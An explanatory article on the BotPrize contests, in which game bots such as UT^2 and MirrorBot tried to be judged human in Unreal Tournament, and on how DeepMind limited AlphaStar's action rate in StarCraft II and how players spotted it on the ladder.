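The first format needed separate rooms, a strict schedule and a pause after each match for the judges to write down their ratings. In 2010 Hingston made judging part of the game. Several humans and bots now played together, and each carried a modified weapon with two firing modes, one for shooting bots and one for shooting humans:

| | Opponent is a bot | Opponent is a human |
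|---|---|---|
| Bot mode | Opponent dies, shooter gains 10 points | Shooter dies and loses 10 points |
| Human mode | Shooter dies and loses 10 points | Opponent dies, shooter gains 10 points |

An ordinary kill was worth one point. The two modes looked and sounded the same, so onlookers could not tell which one a player had used to judge an opponent. The gun worked only once on each opponent, which prevented players from finding the answer by trial and error.

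These rules made it worth shooting on quite weak evidence. If $p$ is the chance that a player's verdict is right, one shot gains on average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

points. A player who is 60% sure gains 2 points on average, as much as from two ordinary kills, although a wrong shot also costs a life. At 80% the gain is 6 points. Since there was no second chance, it could pay to wait and watch.

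*Botprize 2010* is by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, computer scientists from the University of Texas at Austin who had entered a bot called UT^2. They report that human judges liked to observe from rooftops and through a sniper's scope. Judges also tested players by shooting and deliberately missing, or by running away and waiting. They expected a reaction, so a bot that carried on as before could reveal that it wasn't human.

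But the gun changed the human behaviour that the bots were supposed to imitate, since a person who spends a match watching from a roof is not playing an ordinary deathmatch. It also gave people a small reason to look like bots, because a human died if a judge identified them correctly, but if the judge took them for a bot, they survived and the judge died. Nobody seems to have reported playing this way, but the confederates in the first format had no such incentive.

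The bots could also use the gun to judge other players, but they had little success. In 2010, 45.7% of UT^2's verdicts were right, which is worse than a coin toss. The winning bot that year never judged anyone, and Schrum and colleagues concluded that a bot that judges badly would do better not to judge.

### Calculating a humanness rating

In the new format, a player's humanness rating is the percentage of judgments about that player that called it human. Only judgments by humans count. In 2010 human players shot UT^2 with the judging gun 33 times, 24 times in bot mode and 9 times in human mode. Its rating was therefore

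$$\frac{9}{33} = 27.3\%$$

Other bots also judged UT^2 four times and were right each time. Counting their verdicts would have lowered its rating to 9 out of 37, or 24.3%.

The pass mark changed with the format. In 2008 and 2009, a bot had to convince 80% of the judges that it was human, although Risto Miikkulainen of the UT^2 team later recalled 50% as the goal from the start. Arrabales and Muñoz, who built the 2010 winner, describe a bot as passing if judges rate it human in more than 50% of their judgments.

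The table shows how the ratings changed. The averages give each player equal weight, and the 2008 figures are the share of judges who gave the top rating.

| Year | Best bot entered | Average bot entered | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 40% | 20% | 68% |
| 2010 | 31.8% | 21.9% | 50.0% |
| 2012 | 52.2% | 34.0% | about 40–41% |

The 2010 final used three one-hour sessions, each with four 15-minute matches. The five entered bots played alongside six or seven people and one or two of the game's standard bots. Every human was rated higher than every entered bot, and *Optimising Humanness*, by Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva, reports the same result for 2011. But the standard bot, which was not specially designed for the contest, was rated 35.4% in 2010, higher than any of the entries and just below the lowest-rated human, at 35.5%.

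Individual ratings could be based on very few judgments. Mads Frost, the highest-rated human in 2010, had a rating of 80%, but only ten human judgments counted towards it.

### The 2012 result

In September 2012 two bots passed the 50% mark for the first time. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, list the ratings of all six entries:

| Bot | Humanness rating |
|---|---|
| MirrorBot | 52.2% |
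| UT^2 | 51.9% |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | 16.0% |

MirrorBot, by the Romanian doctoral student Mihai Polceanu, copied its opponents' behaviour, while UT^2 relied partly on recordings of human movement. The two teams shared the $7,000 prize.

Reports of the result differ slightly. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* gives both winners 52% and the human players an average of 40%. The winners' figures are rounded, and the paper *MirrorBot* confirms the 52.2%. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Two Teams Win the BotPrize* (2012) puts the human figure at about 41%. Mora and colleagues give 41.4%, but they call it the highest human rating in the contests from 2008 to 2011. That can't be right, because Frost's rating in 2010 was almost twice as high. The 41.4% is probably the human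 average for 2012, which would make the announced 40% a loose rounding.

Both winners passed narrowly. MirrorBot received 12 "human" verdicts out of 23, and UT^2 received 14 out of 27. If one of those verdicts had gone the other way for each bot, MirrorBot would have finished at 47.8% and UT^2 at 48.1%, and neither would have passed.

Miikkulainen said the result was "not a fluke", and he had some evidence for this. UT^2 had won a warm-up contest a month earlier, where it was judged human more often than half of the human players were, according to UT Austin's *The UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human Than Humans* (2012). This suggests that UT^2 was about as convincing as a typical human player in this game, but it doesn't show that its true rating was above 50%.

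The results are even weaker evidence for the claim in some headlines that the bots were more human than humans. If judges had called MirrorBot human 41% of the time, the rate for the average human player, it would still have received at least 12 such verdicts out of 23 about one time in five.

### A pass mark above the human average

More surprisingly, the average human would have failed. Gizmodo argued that the judges "utterly failed" and that the human players should have been rated 100%. The criticism is largely fair, although 100% is too much to expect from fallible judges, since the Delft players also sometimes took a person for an engine. The same Slashdot reader put the standard bots at about 37%, only about four points below the humans. The average entry scored 34%. A judge who ignored what the opponents did and answered "human" 37% of the time would have produced averages close to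 these.

Judges had told humans and bots apart much better in the contest's first year. The gap between the average human's rating and the average bot's was 48 points in 2008, 28 in 2010 and 6 or 7 in 2012. From 2008 to 2012, the bots' average rose by 14 points and the humans' fell by about 27, so roughly two-thirds of the narrowing came from judges recognising fewer humans.

The new format may be part of the reason. In 2008 a judge had ten minutes to compare two opponents, with weakened weapons. In 2010 a player had 15 minutes to deal with about a dozen opponents while trying to win the match. The format doesn't explain the further fall between 2010 and 2012, which could be due to a different group of players.

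The 50% mark also did not allow for the judges' tendency to answer "bot". In 2012 they gave that answer for about six in ten of the humans they judged. An ordinary person would be expected to score 50% only if judges could not tell people from bots and had no preference for either answer. People should score higher if judges could tell the two apart, and could score lower if judges leaned towards "bot".

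The gun's rules may have encouraged this lean, even though the rewards for the two answers were equal. With seven humans and seven bots in a match, each human faces seven bots but only six other humans. A player with no other evidence would score best by firing in bot mode every time, gaining about 0.8 points per shot on average. This slight majority of bots could produce a strong lean towards "bot" whenever the evidence was weak.

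Judges can also lean toward rating players as human. In Laird and Duchi's video study, the judges correctly identified humans 16 times out of 18 but bots only 27 times out of 48. They therefore mistook bots for humans 44% of the time, which is higher than the average person's humanness rating in the 2012 BotPrize. A humanness rating is meaningful only when compared with the ratings the same judges gave real people.

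On that comparison MirrorBot and UT^2 did succeed, because they did at least as well as the average person. Their achievement is less impressive because the standard bot, which wasn't built for the contest, also came close to the average person's score, although the winners still beat it by about 15 points.

The best judges may also have seemed the least human. A Slashdot commenter noticed that the 2012 list of the most human-looking players was the list of the best judges in reverse order. The 2010 results show a similar but weaker pattern. Gordon Calleja was the best judge, with 79% of his verdicts correct, but ranked sixth of the seven humans for humanness. Frost ranked first for humanness and sixth as a judge. A careful judge may spend more time watching and less time fighting, which could look mechanical. With seven players, chance could also produce such a pattern.

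### Judging by video in 2014

The organisers had hoped to announce a harder challenge for 2013, but there was no contest that year, as Conscious Entities' *The bots are back in town* (2014) notes. The 2014 edition added a second group of judges, recruited online, who did not play. This third-person judging made up half of the final score, and judgments by players in the game made up the other half. A bot that convinced 60% of its opponents and 30% of the outside judges would score 45%.

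Outside judges avoid some of the gun's side effects because they have no points to win and no one is shooting at them. But they can't test a player by shooting to miss or running away.

MirrorBot won again, this time without reaching 50%. Mora and colleagues, two of whom had helped build the runner-up, NizorBot, describe both bots as relatively close to that mark. The fourth-placed bot scored 35.7%, according to OVGU's *CIG 2014* (2014), a notice from its programmer's university in Magdeburg. That was well short of a pass, although the notice describes the bot as passing the Turing test "with 35.7%". The test had changed since 2012, so MirrorBot's lower score doesn't mean that it had become less convincing.

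Mora and colleagues refer to 2014 as the contest's last edition. They later ran their own open test, in which anonymous website visitors judged videos of fights. The test included MirrorBot, NizorBot, two combinations of them and a version of MirrorBot tuned to be more aggressive. The aggressive version apparently seemed more human than the original, which fits what the judges said about aggression in 2008.

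## UT^2 and MirrorBot, the bots that won in 2012

UT^2 and MirrorBot finished within half a percentage point of each other but worked very differently. For UT^2, the Texas team evolved a good fighter, restricted what it could do, and gave it recordings of people to follow around the map. Mihai Polceanu built MirrorBot to copy the judge.

### UT^2's list of priorities

*UT^2*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the version they built for the 2011 contest. Schrum and colleagues' poster on the 2012 winner shows the same basic design. The program has 11 modules in a fixed order of priority. About ten times a second, it checks them in that order, and the first module that applies determines the bot's next action.

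The bot's first priority is getting unstuck. Its next priorities are picking up dropped weapons, fetching a few especially valuable items, and finding a better weapon if it has only the ones it started with. Judging, observing, fighting and chasing rank lower, and the bot explores the map when it has nothing else to do. The designers wrote most of this by hand, and evolution produced only the neural network that moves the bot during a fight.

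### Evolving a fighter

The network's inputs included the rough direction of each enemy, the distance to nearby walls, and properties of the bot's weapon and of nearby items. The 2011 version also had sensors that estimated what the opponent was doing, such as approaching, retreating or strafing (stepping sideways). The network could make the bot approach, retreat, strafe left or right, stand still or go to the nearest item, and could also make it jump. In 2010 the network had also controlled when the bot shot, but the 2011 bot favoured shooting whenever it had a target.

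Evolution started with networks that had few connections and no nodes between input and output. Random mutations then changed the strength of a connection, added a connection or added a node. Some connections carried a signal to the next time step, which gave the network a short memory. The networks fought the game's standard bots on a small map so that they spent most of their time in combat.

Schrum and colleagues scored each network on damage dealt, damage received, and collisions with walls and other parts of the map. They did not add the scores together. Instead, they used the idea of dominance, under which one network dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Here are three networks with invented scores:

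| Network | Damage dealt | Damage received | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 | 10 |
| B | 250 | 220 | 15 |
| C | 150 | 80 | 4 |

A dominates B because it did better on all three goals. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A did more damage and C stayed safer. The selection method, NSGA-II, therefore puts A and C in the top layer and B in the next one. In each generation it sorts parents and children together this way and keeps the better half. When only part of a layer fits, it keeps the networks whose scores differ most from the others'. This produces fighters that range from reckless to cautious.

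The 2010 version had six goals, according to Schrum and colleagues, including accuracy and behaving differently from the other networks. They later cut these to three because NSGA-II has trouble telling solutions apart when there are many goals. A simple calculation shows why. If two networks' scores are random and independent, the chance that one beats the other on all $k$ goals is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

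That is one in four for three goals but only one in 32 for six. With six goals, most networks end up in the same few layers, so the method has little basis for choosing between them.

None of the three remaining goals rewards looking human.

### Limits on aim and movement

To make the bot more human-like, the designers restricted its aim, making its shots less accurate the more it and its target were moving and the farther apart they were. Neither the 2011 paper nor the poster gives a formula, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose the bot's aim is off by one degree when both players stand still and by three degrees when both are running. At 10 metres, a one-degree error puts a shot 17 centimetres off, so it probably still hits. At 40 metres, a three-degree error puts it about two metres off.

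Evolution then optimized the networks' play within this limit. A network had to do more damage by moving to better positions, because it could not rely on hitting distant targets while running at full speed, as a bot with perfect aim could. The limit removed the perfect accuracy that had given some bots away in 2008.

The bot also had a list of forbidden and compulsory moves. It could not retreat with a wall directly behind it, or keep approaching an opponent who was already very close. It had to stand still when using a sniping weapon from far away or from high ground. Schrum and colleagues based these rules on their own knowledge of what players consider human-like.

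In the University of Texas at Austin's *UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human Than Human*, Risto Miikkulainen says that a network evolved to be good "also acted much like humans do", so the team did not need to add resemblance to human recordings as a goal. But the designers had already ruled out much of the unacceptable behaviour. In the 2011 paper, he and his colleagues write that they restricted evolved behaviour because it is generally not inherently human-like.

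The slides about the 2010 contest list experiments the team planned for the fighting network, such as removing individual moves and comparing the network with a bot that chose its moves at random. These were meant to test whether the network fought well, not whether judges would take it for a person.

In *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, Laird and Duchi describe the bot they used in a small video study of the shooting game Quake. They could vary its aiming skill separately from its decision time, aggressiveness and number of tactics. Their results give some support to limiting a bot's aim, but don't show that UT^2's particular limit was the right one.

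### Getting stuck

A bot that runs into walls looks inhuman even if its aim is poor. UT^2 planned routes along the network of points supplied with each map, but a late command or a collision with another player could push it off course. One map in the 2010 contest had narrow hallways that the network did not reach. When UT^2 ended up in one, it often bumped into a wall while trying to get back. Judges knew that people don't play like this and used it to recognise bots.

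To address this, the team recorded human players. Each recording lists the positions a player passed through and the time at each. When UT^2 replays one, it finds a recorded point near its own position, runs there, and plans its move to the next point before it arrives. It spaces the points by estimating how far it will travel before its next decision. Aiming too close would make it stall after every decision, and aiming too far ahead would make it change direction abruptly.

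For the 2011 version, the players ran around each map alone, collecting items and exploring as much as they could. They played alone because people dodge and turn erratically in a fight, which would look strange if a bot repeated it with no opponent nearby. The team split the recordings wherever a player died or jumped from one place to another, and threw away pieces that were too short.

When the bot got stuck, it first tried a simple scripted action, such as moving away from the wall. If that kept failing, it followed a recording of a human player, and if no recording helped, it acted at random. It also followed recordings when it had nobody to fight and nothing to collect, so that it explored the map along routes people had taken.

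Replay has limits that a human player does not. UT^2 needed separate recordings for every map, so it could not use replay on an unfamiliar one. In 2010 it also failed to get past some low obstacles, because repeating a person's path sometimes required a well-timed jump that the replay did not include. It had trouble in flowing water too, where the same movement commands had a different effect.

### What the replay experiments measured

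Schrum and colleagues ran the 2011 bot without recordings, with recordings only for getting unstuck, with recordings only for exploring, and with recordings for both purposes. Each version played ten games on one map. The last version generally spent the least time stuck, and the team thought it looked the smoothest and most human-like.

An earlier test of the 2010 bot suggests that the recordings deserve less of the credit. The team compared them with a short script that mostly jumped in a random direction, ran forward or headed for the nearest item. Each version played 30 ten-minute games on each of three maps. Both methods worked better than doing nothing, but the bot spent about as much time stuck when it used the recordings as when it used the script. With the recordings, it got free sooner on average each time it was stuck, but the results were too noisy to establish a difference.

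The bot therefore didn't need human data to get unstuck. The recordings may still have made its movement look better, which the script was not designed to do, but the evidence for that is the designers' impression. *Navigation Turing Test* (2021), a paper on judging how characters move, mentions the team's approach as an example of detecting mistakes by rules. That description fits, because counting stuck moments can reveal an obvious fault but can't show whether the rest of the movement looks human.

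Movement alone can matter to judges. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), people compared videos of a person and several programs navigating a video game. They could reliably tell all but one of the programs from the person. No one seems to have run a comparable test of UT^2 with and without its recordings.

### Pursuing one enemy

Judges in 2009 had complained about bots that "forgot" an opponent, and the Texas team listed problems with following among the reasons UT^2 lost in 2010. This fault concerns whom the bot focuses on, so the accuracy of its aim makes no difference.

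UT^2 picked one opponent and defined most of its combat moves relative to that player. To strafe, for example, it moved sideways around the opponent instead of across the map. It also kept looking at the opponent, so it seemed focused on a single enemy. If the opponent got away during a fight, the chasing module made the bot go after them. PC Gamer's *Unreal Tournament 2004 custom bots pass a deathmatch Turing test* pointed readers to clips of UT^2 stalking its human opponents.

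Chasing ranked ninth among the bot's 11 priorities, so a dropped weapon could end a pursuit, and a nearby item that doubled the bot's damage could even draw it out of a fight. The 2011 paper includes no test of the bot without the chasing module, so the claim that pursuit made UT^2 look more human is the designers' opinion, although it agrees with what the judges had said.

The team also made UT^2 imitate the human judges' habit of standing back to watch. The bot observed opponents it had not yet judged, unless it was under threat. If they kept ignoring it, it eventually moved in to judge them.

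### How MirrorBot copied its judges

MirrorBot behaved like a fairly conventional bot most of the time. Mora and colleagues describe a default module that collected items, fought, and aimed either at an enemy or at a point on its route, as though anticipating what might appear there. The bot used the map's network of points to navigate, but distorted its movement somewhat to hide the mechanical way bots travel from point to point. This addressed part of the problem that UT^2 handled with recordings.

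A second module did the mirroring. MirrorBot treated every player as peaceful until that player shot at it, on the assumption that someone who met an opponent and did not shoot was probably a judge taking a closer look. While facing such a player, the bot recorded their aim, movement, jumping, crouching, firing and choice of weapon. It then replayed these actions after a short delay, while facing the player and keeping a constant distance.

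If a judge stopped in front of MirrorBot, stepped to one side, jumped twice and switched weapons, MirrorBot would do the same. To the judge, it could look as if another player had noticed and was playing along. Judges expected some kind of response, so a bot that ignored these actions would give itself away.

The delay was meant to keep the judge from noticing the copying. Mora and colleagues report that MirrorBot's delay was originally set to 115 milliseconds, about half the 230-millisecond average reaction time of professionals in the fighting game mentioned earlier. Other lags in the system could have made the actual delay longer. Either the judges did not notice how fast the bot responded, or they did not hold it against the bot.

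Like UT^2, MirrorBot could simulate a grudge. After marking an opponent as its "nemesis", it attacked that player on sight for about eight seconds.

Mirroring worked badly when the other player did little. Mora and colleagues observed that MirrorBot sometimes just waited for its opponent to act, or moved around them without reacting properly. A person would probably lose patience and attack. Mirroring also depended on other players holding their fire, which is common in a contest where people are trying to judge one another but rare in an ordinary match.

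In *MirrorBot*, Polceanu compares his bot with earlier entries and argues that mirroring made it seem more human. He may be right, but the earlier entries also moved, aimed and chose weapons differently, so the comparison can't show how much mirroring contributed. Without ratings for a version with mirroring switched off, his conclusion is a matter of judgment.

### Two ways to look human

After the 2010 contest, the Texas team also suggested that copying opponents might help, and they added sensors to the 2011 version partly so that a network could evolve this behaviour. But evolution would favour copying only if it helped the bot do damage or stay alive. MirrorBot copied people when nobody was fighting, so UT^2's evolution was unlikely to produce the same behaviour.

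UT^2's success suggests that a bot can look human without a general theory of human behaviour, if its designers remove enough of the faults that judges notice. They had to find these faults one by one, and a bot with a good combat network could still get stuck in a hallway. The approach also depends on knowing what the judges will notice, which is why the team's experience in earlier contests was so useful.

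MirrorBot relied less on a model of how people usually behave because it copied the judge's own movements, which were human. If mirroring did fool the judges, they were responding at least partly to their own behaviour. That would usefully show that judges can mistake responsiveness for humanity, but it would show much less about whether the bot could act like a person on its own.

The contest result does not show which approach is better, because the two ratings were almost identical and each came from fewer than 30 judgments. A fairer test would be to record both bots in ordinary matches and have people who had not played judge the recordings, since MirrorBot could not copy those judges.

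### The Málaga and Granada study

Mora and colleagues took a step in that direction with the two best bots of 2014, MirrorBot and NizorBot. NizorBot follows rules modelled on the play of an expert human. Its designers tuned 26 settings with an evolutionary algorithm, while human experts watched videos and locked in the features that looked most human.

The researchers built two hybrid bots. MIRZorBot combines NizorBot's decision rules and weapon selection with MirrorBot's navigation and mirroring. NIZRorBot is almost entirely NizorBot but uses MirrorBot's navigation, because the researchers considered navigation the weakest part of the original design.

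They also evolved a more aggressive MirrorBot, called EVOMirBot, by varying 12 of its settings. Each candidate fought NizorBot for one minute and received a score of

$$50 \times \text{kills} - 5 \times \text{deaths} + \text{damage dealt} - \frac{\text{damage received}}{10}$$

One kill therefore offset ten deaths in the score. With invented figures, a reckless bot that killed three times, died five times, dealt 400 points of damage and received 500 would score 475. A cautious bot that killed once, never died, dealt 150 points and received 50 would score 195.

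The evolution ran ten times, with 30 candidates and 50 generations each time. Scores were noisy, since the same bot could do well in one match and badly in the next. Mora and colleagues did not pick the candidate with the highest score, but the one from the last generations that looked most human to them. Some of its settings changed a lot:

| Setting | MirrorBot | EVOMirBot |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent imitating a player | 8.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
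| Highest aggression level at which it would imitate a player, from 1 to 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Delay before repeating a movement | 115 ms | 25 ms |
| Time before it considered a target lost | 3.0 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time it treated a player as its nemesis | 8.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

EVOMirBot imitated fewer opponents and fought more of them, as the scoring encouraged. But not every change made it more aggressive, since it also stayed hostile to opponents for less than half as long. Its delay of 25 milliseconds is far too short for a human reaction, but a one-minute fight against another bot did not reward keeping a believable delay.

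Sixty-one anonymous visitors to a website then watched seven 20-second videos, each showing a fight between two players, and decided which of them were human. Mora and colleagues divided each bot's "human" votes by 122, the most it could receive from 61 viewers of two videos:

| Bot | "Human" votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NizorBot | 57 | 46.7% |
| EVOMirBot | 53 | 43.4% |
| MIRZorBot | 51 | 41.8% |
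| MirrorBot | 47 | 38.5% |
| NIZRorBot | 46 | 37.7% |

Mora and colleagues call EVOMirBot an apparent improvement on MirrorBot based on a difference of six votes. Even if every vote were independent, a gap of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance, and the first and last bots are only nine points apart. The paper also doesn't report how often viewers recognised the real humans, so we can't tell from the scores how close any bot came to human level.

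The number of videos raises another doubt. Mora and colleagues say that every bot appeared once with a human and once with another bot, but five bots can't be split into pairs. There may have been seven videos, five with a human and two between bots, which would leave one bot with a single video. If so, dividing that bot's votes by 122 halved its score.

The two hybrids come closest to a test of mirroring, since both use MirrorBot's navigation but only MIRZorBot uses its mirroring module. MIRZorBot received five more votes than NIZRorBot, but that difference is again too small to mean much, and the hybrids differed in other ways. NIZRorBot scored below the original NizorBot, although the researchers thought its navigation was better. They suspect that the new module conflicted with NizorBot's way of choosing targets. A larger audience would have given a clearer ranking but still not shown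 how well mirroring fools a judge inside the game, because the bots were not copying the people who watched the videos.

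## AlphaStar's limited action rate in StarCraft II

UT^2's designers made its aim worse partly so that judges would take it for a person. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had a different reason for limiting how fast AlphaStar could act in the strategy game StarCraft II. It wanted the program to beat people through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

In a standard game of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings, train an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Both players act at the same time, and each sees only what is near their own units. A player with a smaller army can still win a battle by controlling individual units better, so speed matters a great deal.

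### Why people click so much

Speed in StarCraft II is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Professionals average more than 300, but many of those actions achieve nothing. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes how the Polish professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz reached 615 APM over five seconds early in a game, when little was happening. He was using hotkeys to switch rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, possibly to warm up his fingers.

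Other actions are useful but take almost no effort. Serral, one of the best players in the world, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key to repeat a command. Korzekwa also played two games against the built-in computer opponent, one normally and one with as many pointless clicks as he could manage. The extra clicks raised his average from 50 to 130 APM, but the two games went about equally well.

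### The matches announced in January 2019

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, MaNa and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each. Every game was Protoss against Protoss, although TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January, when it published its account of the matches, *AlphaStar* (2019).

AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It acted an average of 350 milliseconds after observing something. But it did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, because it received data on every visible unit at once, as if it were playing with a zoomed-out view. DeepMind argued that this mattered little, because AlphaStar switched its attention between places about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better strategy and better decisions in combat,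 not through its click rate, reactions or view.

DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, and rated it internally as almost equal to the original. MaNa beat a prototype of this version in a live match in January. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the league that produced the agents that had beaten him, so the result doesn't show how much the original's wider view helped.

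### The same average with a different peak

Critics objected that the average APM hid short bursts of very fast and precise control. Suppose a human and an agent each make 300 actions in a minute, divided into twelve five-second periods. Two of those periods contain fights, and 40% of the human's actions are redundant. The figures are invented:

| | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in each of ten quiet periods | 25 | 20 |
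| Actions in each of two fights | 25 | 50 |
| Average APM | 300 | 300 |
| Peak APM over five seconds | 300 | 600 |
| Useful actions in each fight | 15 | 50 |

The agent has the same average as the human but makes more than three times as many useful actions when they matter most. The average doesn't show this because it doesn't reflect when the actions happened, just as a match rate in chess doesn't reflect which positions the good moves came in. Limiting the agent to the human's peak of 25 would narrow the gap, but the agent would still make 25 useful actions in each fight, compared with the human's 15.

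The January version did limit its peak action rate. Members of the AlphaStar team told Reddit users that the caps were 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over a minute. The agent in the example would stay within all four if its two fights were half a minute apart.

Korzekwa found that in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average action rate (180 APM to MaNa's 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 to 615). But MaNa's peak came from the pointless switching early in the game, while AlphaStar's came during a battle that probably decided the result.

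He then examined 15 games between human professionals. Outside combat, players often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and he found no clear case above about 450 once he allowed for redundant clicks and orders unrelated to combat. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, with no wasted clicks. It needed a burst of almost 500 APM in every game it won, whereas one human professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

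Korzekwa decided by eye which periods counted as combat, and his software could misplace actions by a few seconds, which is a serious error when the periods are only five seconds long. The difference is probably still too big for these errors to explain. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match, but nobody can tell from these games whether AlphaStar would have lost without the bursts.

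A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster* wrote that the most extreme burst was unusual, and that in most fights AlphaStar clicked about as often as its opponent but its clicks were "just better". If so, a lower cap on actions would have removed only part of AlphaStar's advantage, because it would not have made each click less precise.

On 29 January DeepMind added a clarification to its graph of average APM, explaining that rapid-fire hotkeys made TLO's figure so high and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The critic Pietikäinen, whose argument Boing Boing summarised, suspected that AlphaStar had learned pointless clicking from human games and that this forced DeepMind to set loose limits. The match data can't confirm this guess about DeepMind's reasons.

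### The revised limits

DeepMind published a new version of AlphaStar in *Nature* in October 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note that StarCraft's designers built the game for human reaction times and action rates, so removing those limits changes it. They acknowledge that no idea of fairness is universally accepted for real-time matches between people and computers. They set the new limits after consulting professional players and staff at Blizzard Entertainment, which makes the game.

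AlphaStar could now make at most 22 actions, not counting duplicates, in any five-second window. That is 264 a minute, but the figure isn't directly comparable with a human's APM. According to DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), one of these actions can combine selecting units, choosing what they should do and picking a target. The game may count that as three actions, so 22 of them in five seconds could register as up to 792 APM. The January cap allowed 50 actions in five seconds, so the new cap seems to be less than half as high, although the team may have counted actions slightly differently.

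The new version also had to move a camera to see the details of enemy units and to carry out some actions, such as constructing buildings. Each camera movement used one of the 22 actions, although the game doesn't count camera movements in a person's APM. Looking around during a battle therefore left AlphaStar with fewer actions for fighting. Vinyals and colleagues found in tests that the camera made it weaker.

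AlphaStar's reactions had two sources of delay. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act, and it decided in advance when to look next, on average after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds. If something unexpected happened at a random moment, AlphaStar would notice it after at least 185 milliseconds on average and respond about 110 milliseconds after that, a total of roughly 300 milliseconds. This is close to the delay reported in January, so the main changes were to the action rate and the view.

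With these limits, AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, whose ladder matches players of similar strength. The final version won 61 of its 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Its ratings, on a scale similar to Elo, were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues report that this placed it in the Grandmaster league, reserved for the top 200 players in a region, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. TLO, the professional it had beaten 5–0, was rated 6,336, so AlphaStar was very strong but not clearly the better player.

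Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with different action limits in a simplified setting. Lower limits made AlphaStar much weaker, but higher limits made it weaker too. The researchers suggest that a faster agent may spend more of its training refining its control of units and less learning varied strategies. Speed may still help an agent that has already learned good strategy.

### How players recognised AlphaStar on the ladder

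Before the ladder games began in July 2019, Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously against people who had opted in. DeepMind wanted opponents to use their normal strategies, which they might not do if they knew they were facing a program. The secrecy also created an unintended identification test, since thousands of players now had reason to wonder whether an opponent was AlphaStar.

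The first big clue players noticed was that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Scientific American confirms that these were AlphaStar's. Replays also showed actions that looked extremely difficult or impossible for a person, though the article gives no examples. Vinyals and colleagues write that they stopped that round of testing early because AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games. In the final round, they spread the games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to find.

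The equal game counts were strong evidence, but they would have appeared even if AlphaStar had played exactly like a person. They presumably came from the design of the experiment, which gave the agents for the three races the same number of games.

Players also searched for clues in individual games. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch streamer, became suspicious when an opponent in a hopeless position lifted its buildings off the ground and dropped workers into his base to attack his units. Lowko won, watched the replay and found that the opponent had never used control groups, the hotkeys that people assign to sets of units to select them quickly. Korzekwa knew of no strong player who played without them. Other players posted dozens of replays of suspected AlphaStar games that also lacked control groups. They noticed opponents who trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed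 buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks, or stuck with a plan that was failing.

These identifications were guesses. The missing control groups are the best clue because AlphaStar's interface let it select any set of units directly, so it had no need for the hotkeys. A lower action limit would not have hidden their absence. The strategic blunders are much weaker evidence because people make them too.

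The number of suspected games is also misleading. If players looked for opponents who didn't use control groups, the replays they posted wouldn't show any control groups, whether or not the opponent was AlphaStar. AlphaStar also played only a few hundred of the games on a busy server, so most opponents who showed one of its odd habits could have been people, even if few people had that habit.

Korzekwa doesn't report how many of the guesses were right. DeepMind later released replays of all AlphaStar's online games, so a researcher could compare them with the replays players had posted. That would show how many of the suspected opponents were really AlphaStar, but measuring how often players failed to recognize AlphaStar would also require their opinions of opponents they had not suspected.

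It is also unclear whether anyone recognised AlphaStar during a game. Most of the evidence came from replays, which record every command and can be watched repeatedly. AlphaStar may therefore have passed as human to its opponents during games and still been easy to recognise from its commands in the replays.

### Were the new limits fair?

DeepMind relies partly on the opinions of professionals to make its case. TLO found AlphaStar's control excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that the new version sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once, which he considered fair and more human-like. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, compared its speed and reflexes to those of the best players. Their experience makes these opinions valuable, but TLO had helped set the limits and was an author of the *Nature* paper, so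 his approval was not independent.

The paper also compares action rates in the ladder games. The lower set of figures, evidently AlphaStar's, gives averages of 200 to 259 APM depending on race, against 234 to 317 for humans. The 99.9th percentile ranged from 537 to 823 APM across races for AlphaStar, and from 789 to 1,663 for humans.

These human peaks have the same problem as TLO's average in January. The highest is 4,199 APM, or about 70 actions a second, which must come largely from holding down keys. Vinyals and colleagues therefore also compare "effective" actions, using the game's own count, which is meant to leave out redundant actions. This is a better measure, but it doesn't separate fighting from routine production.

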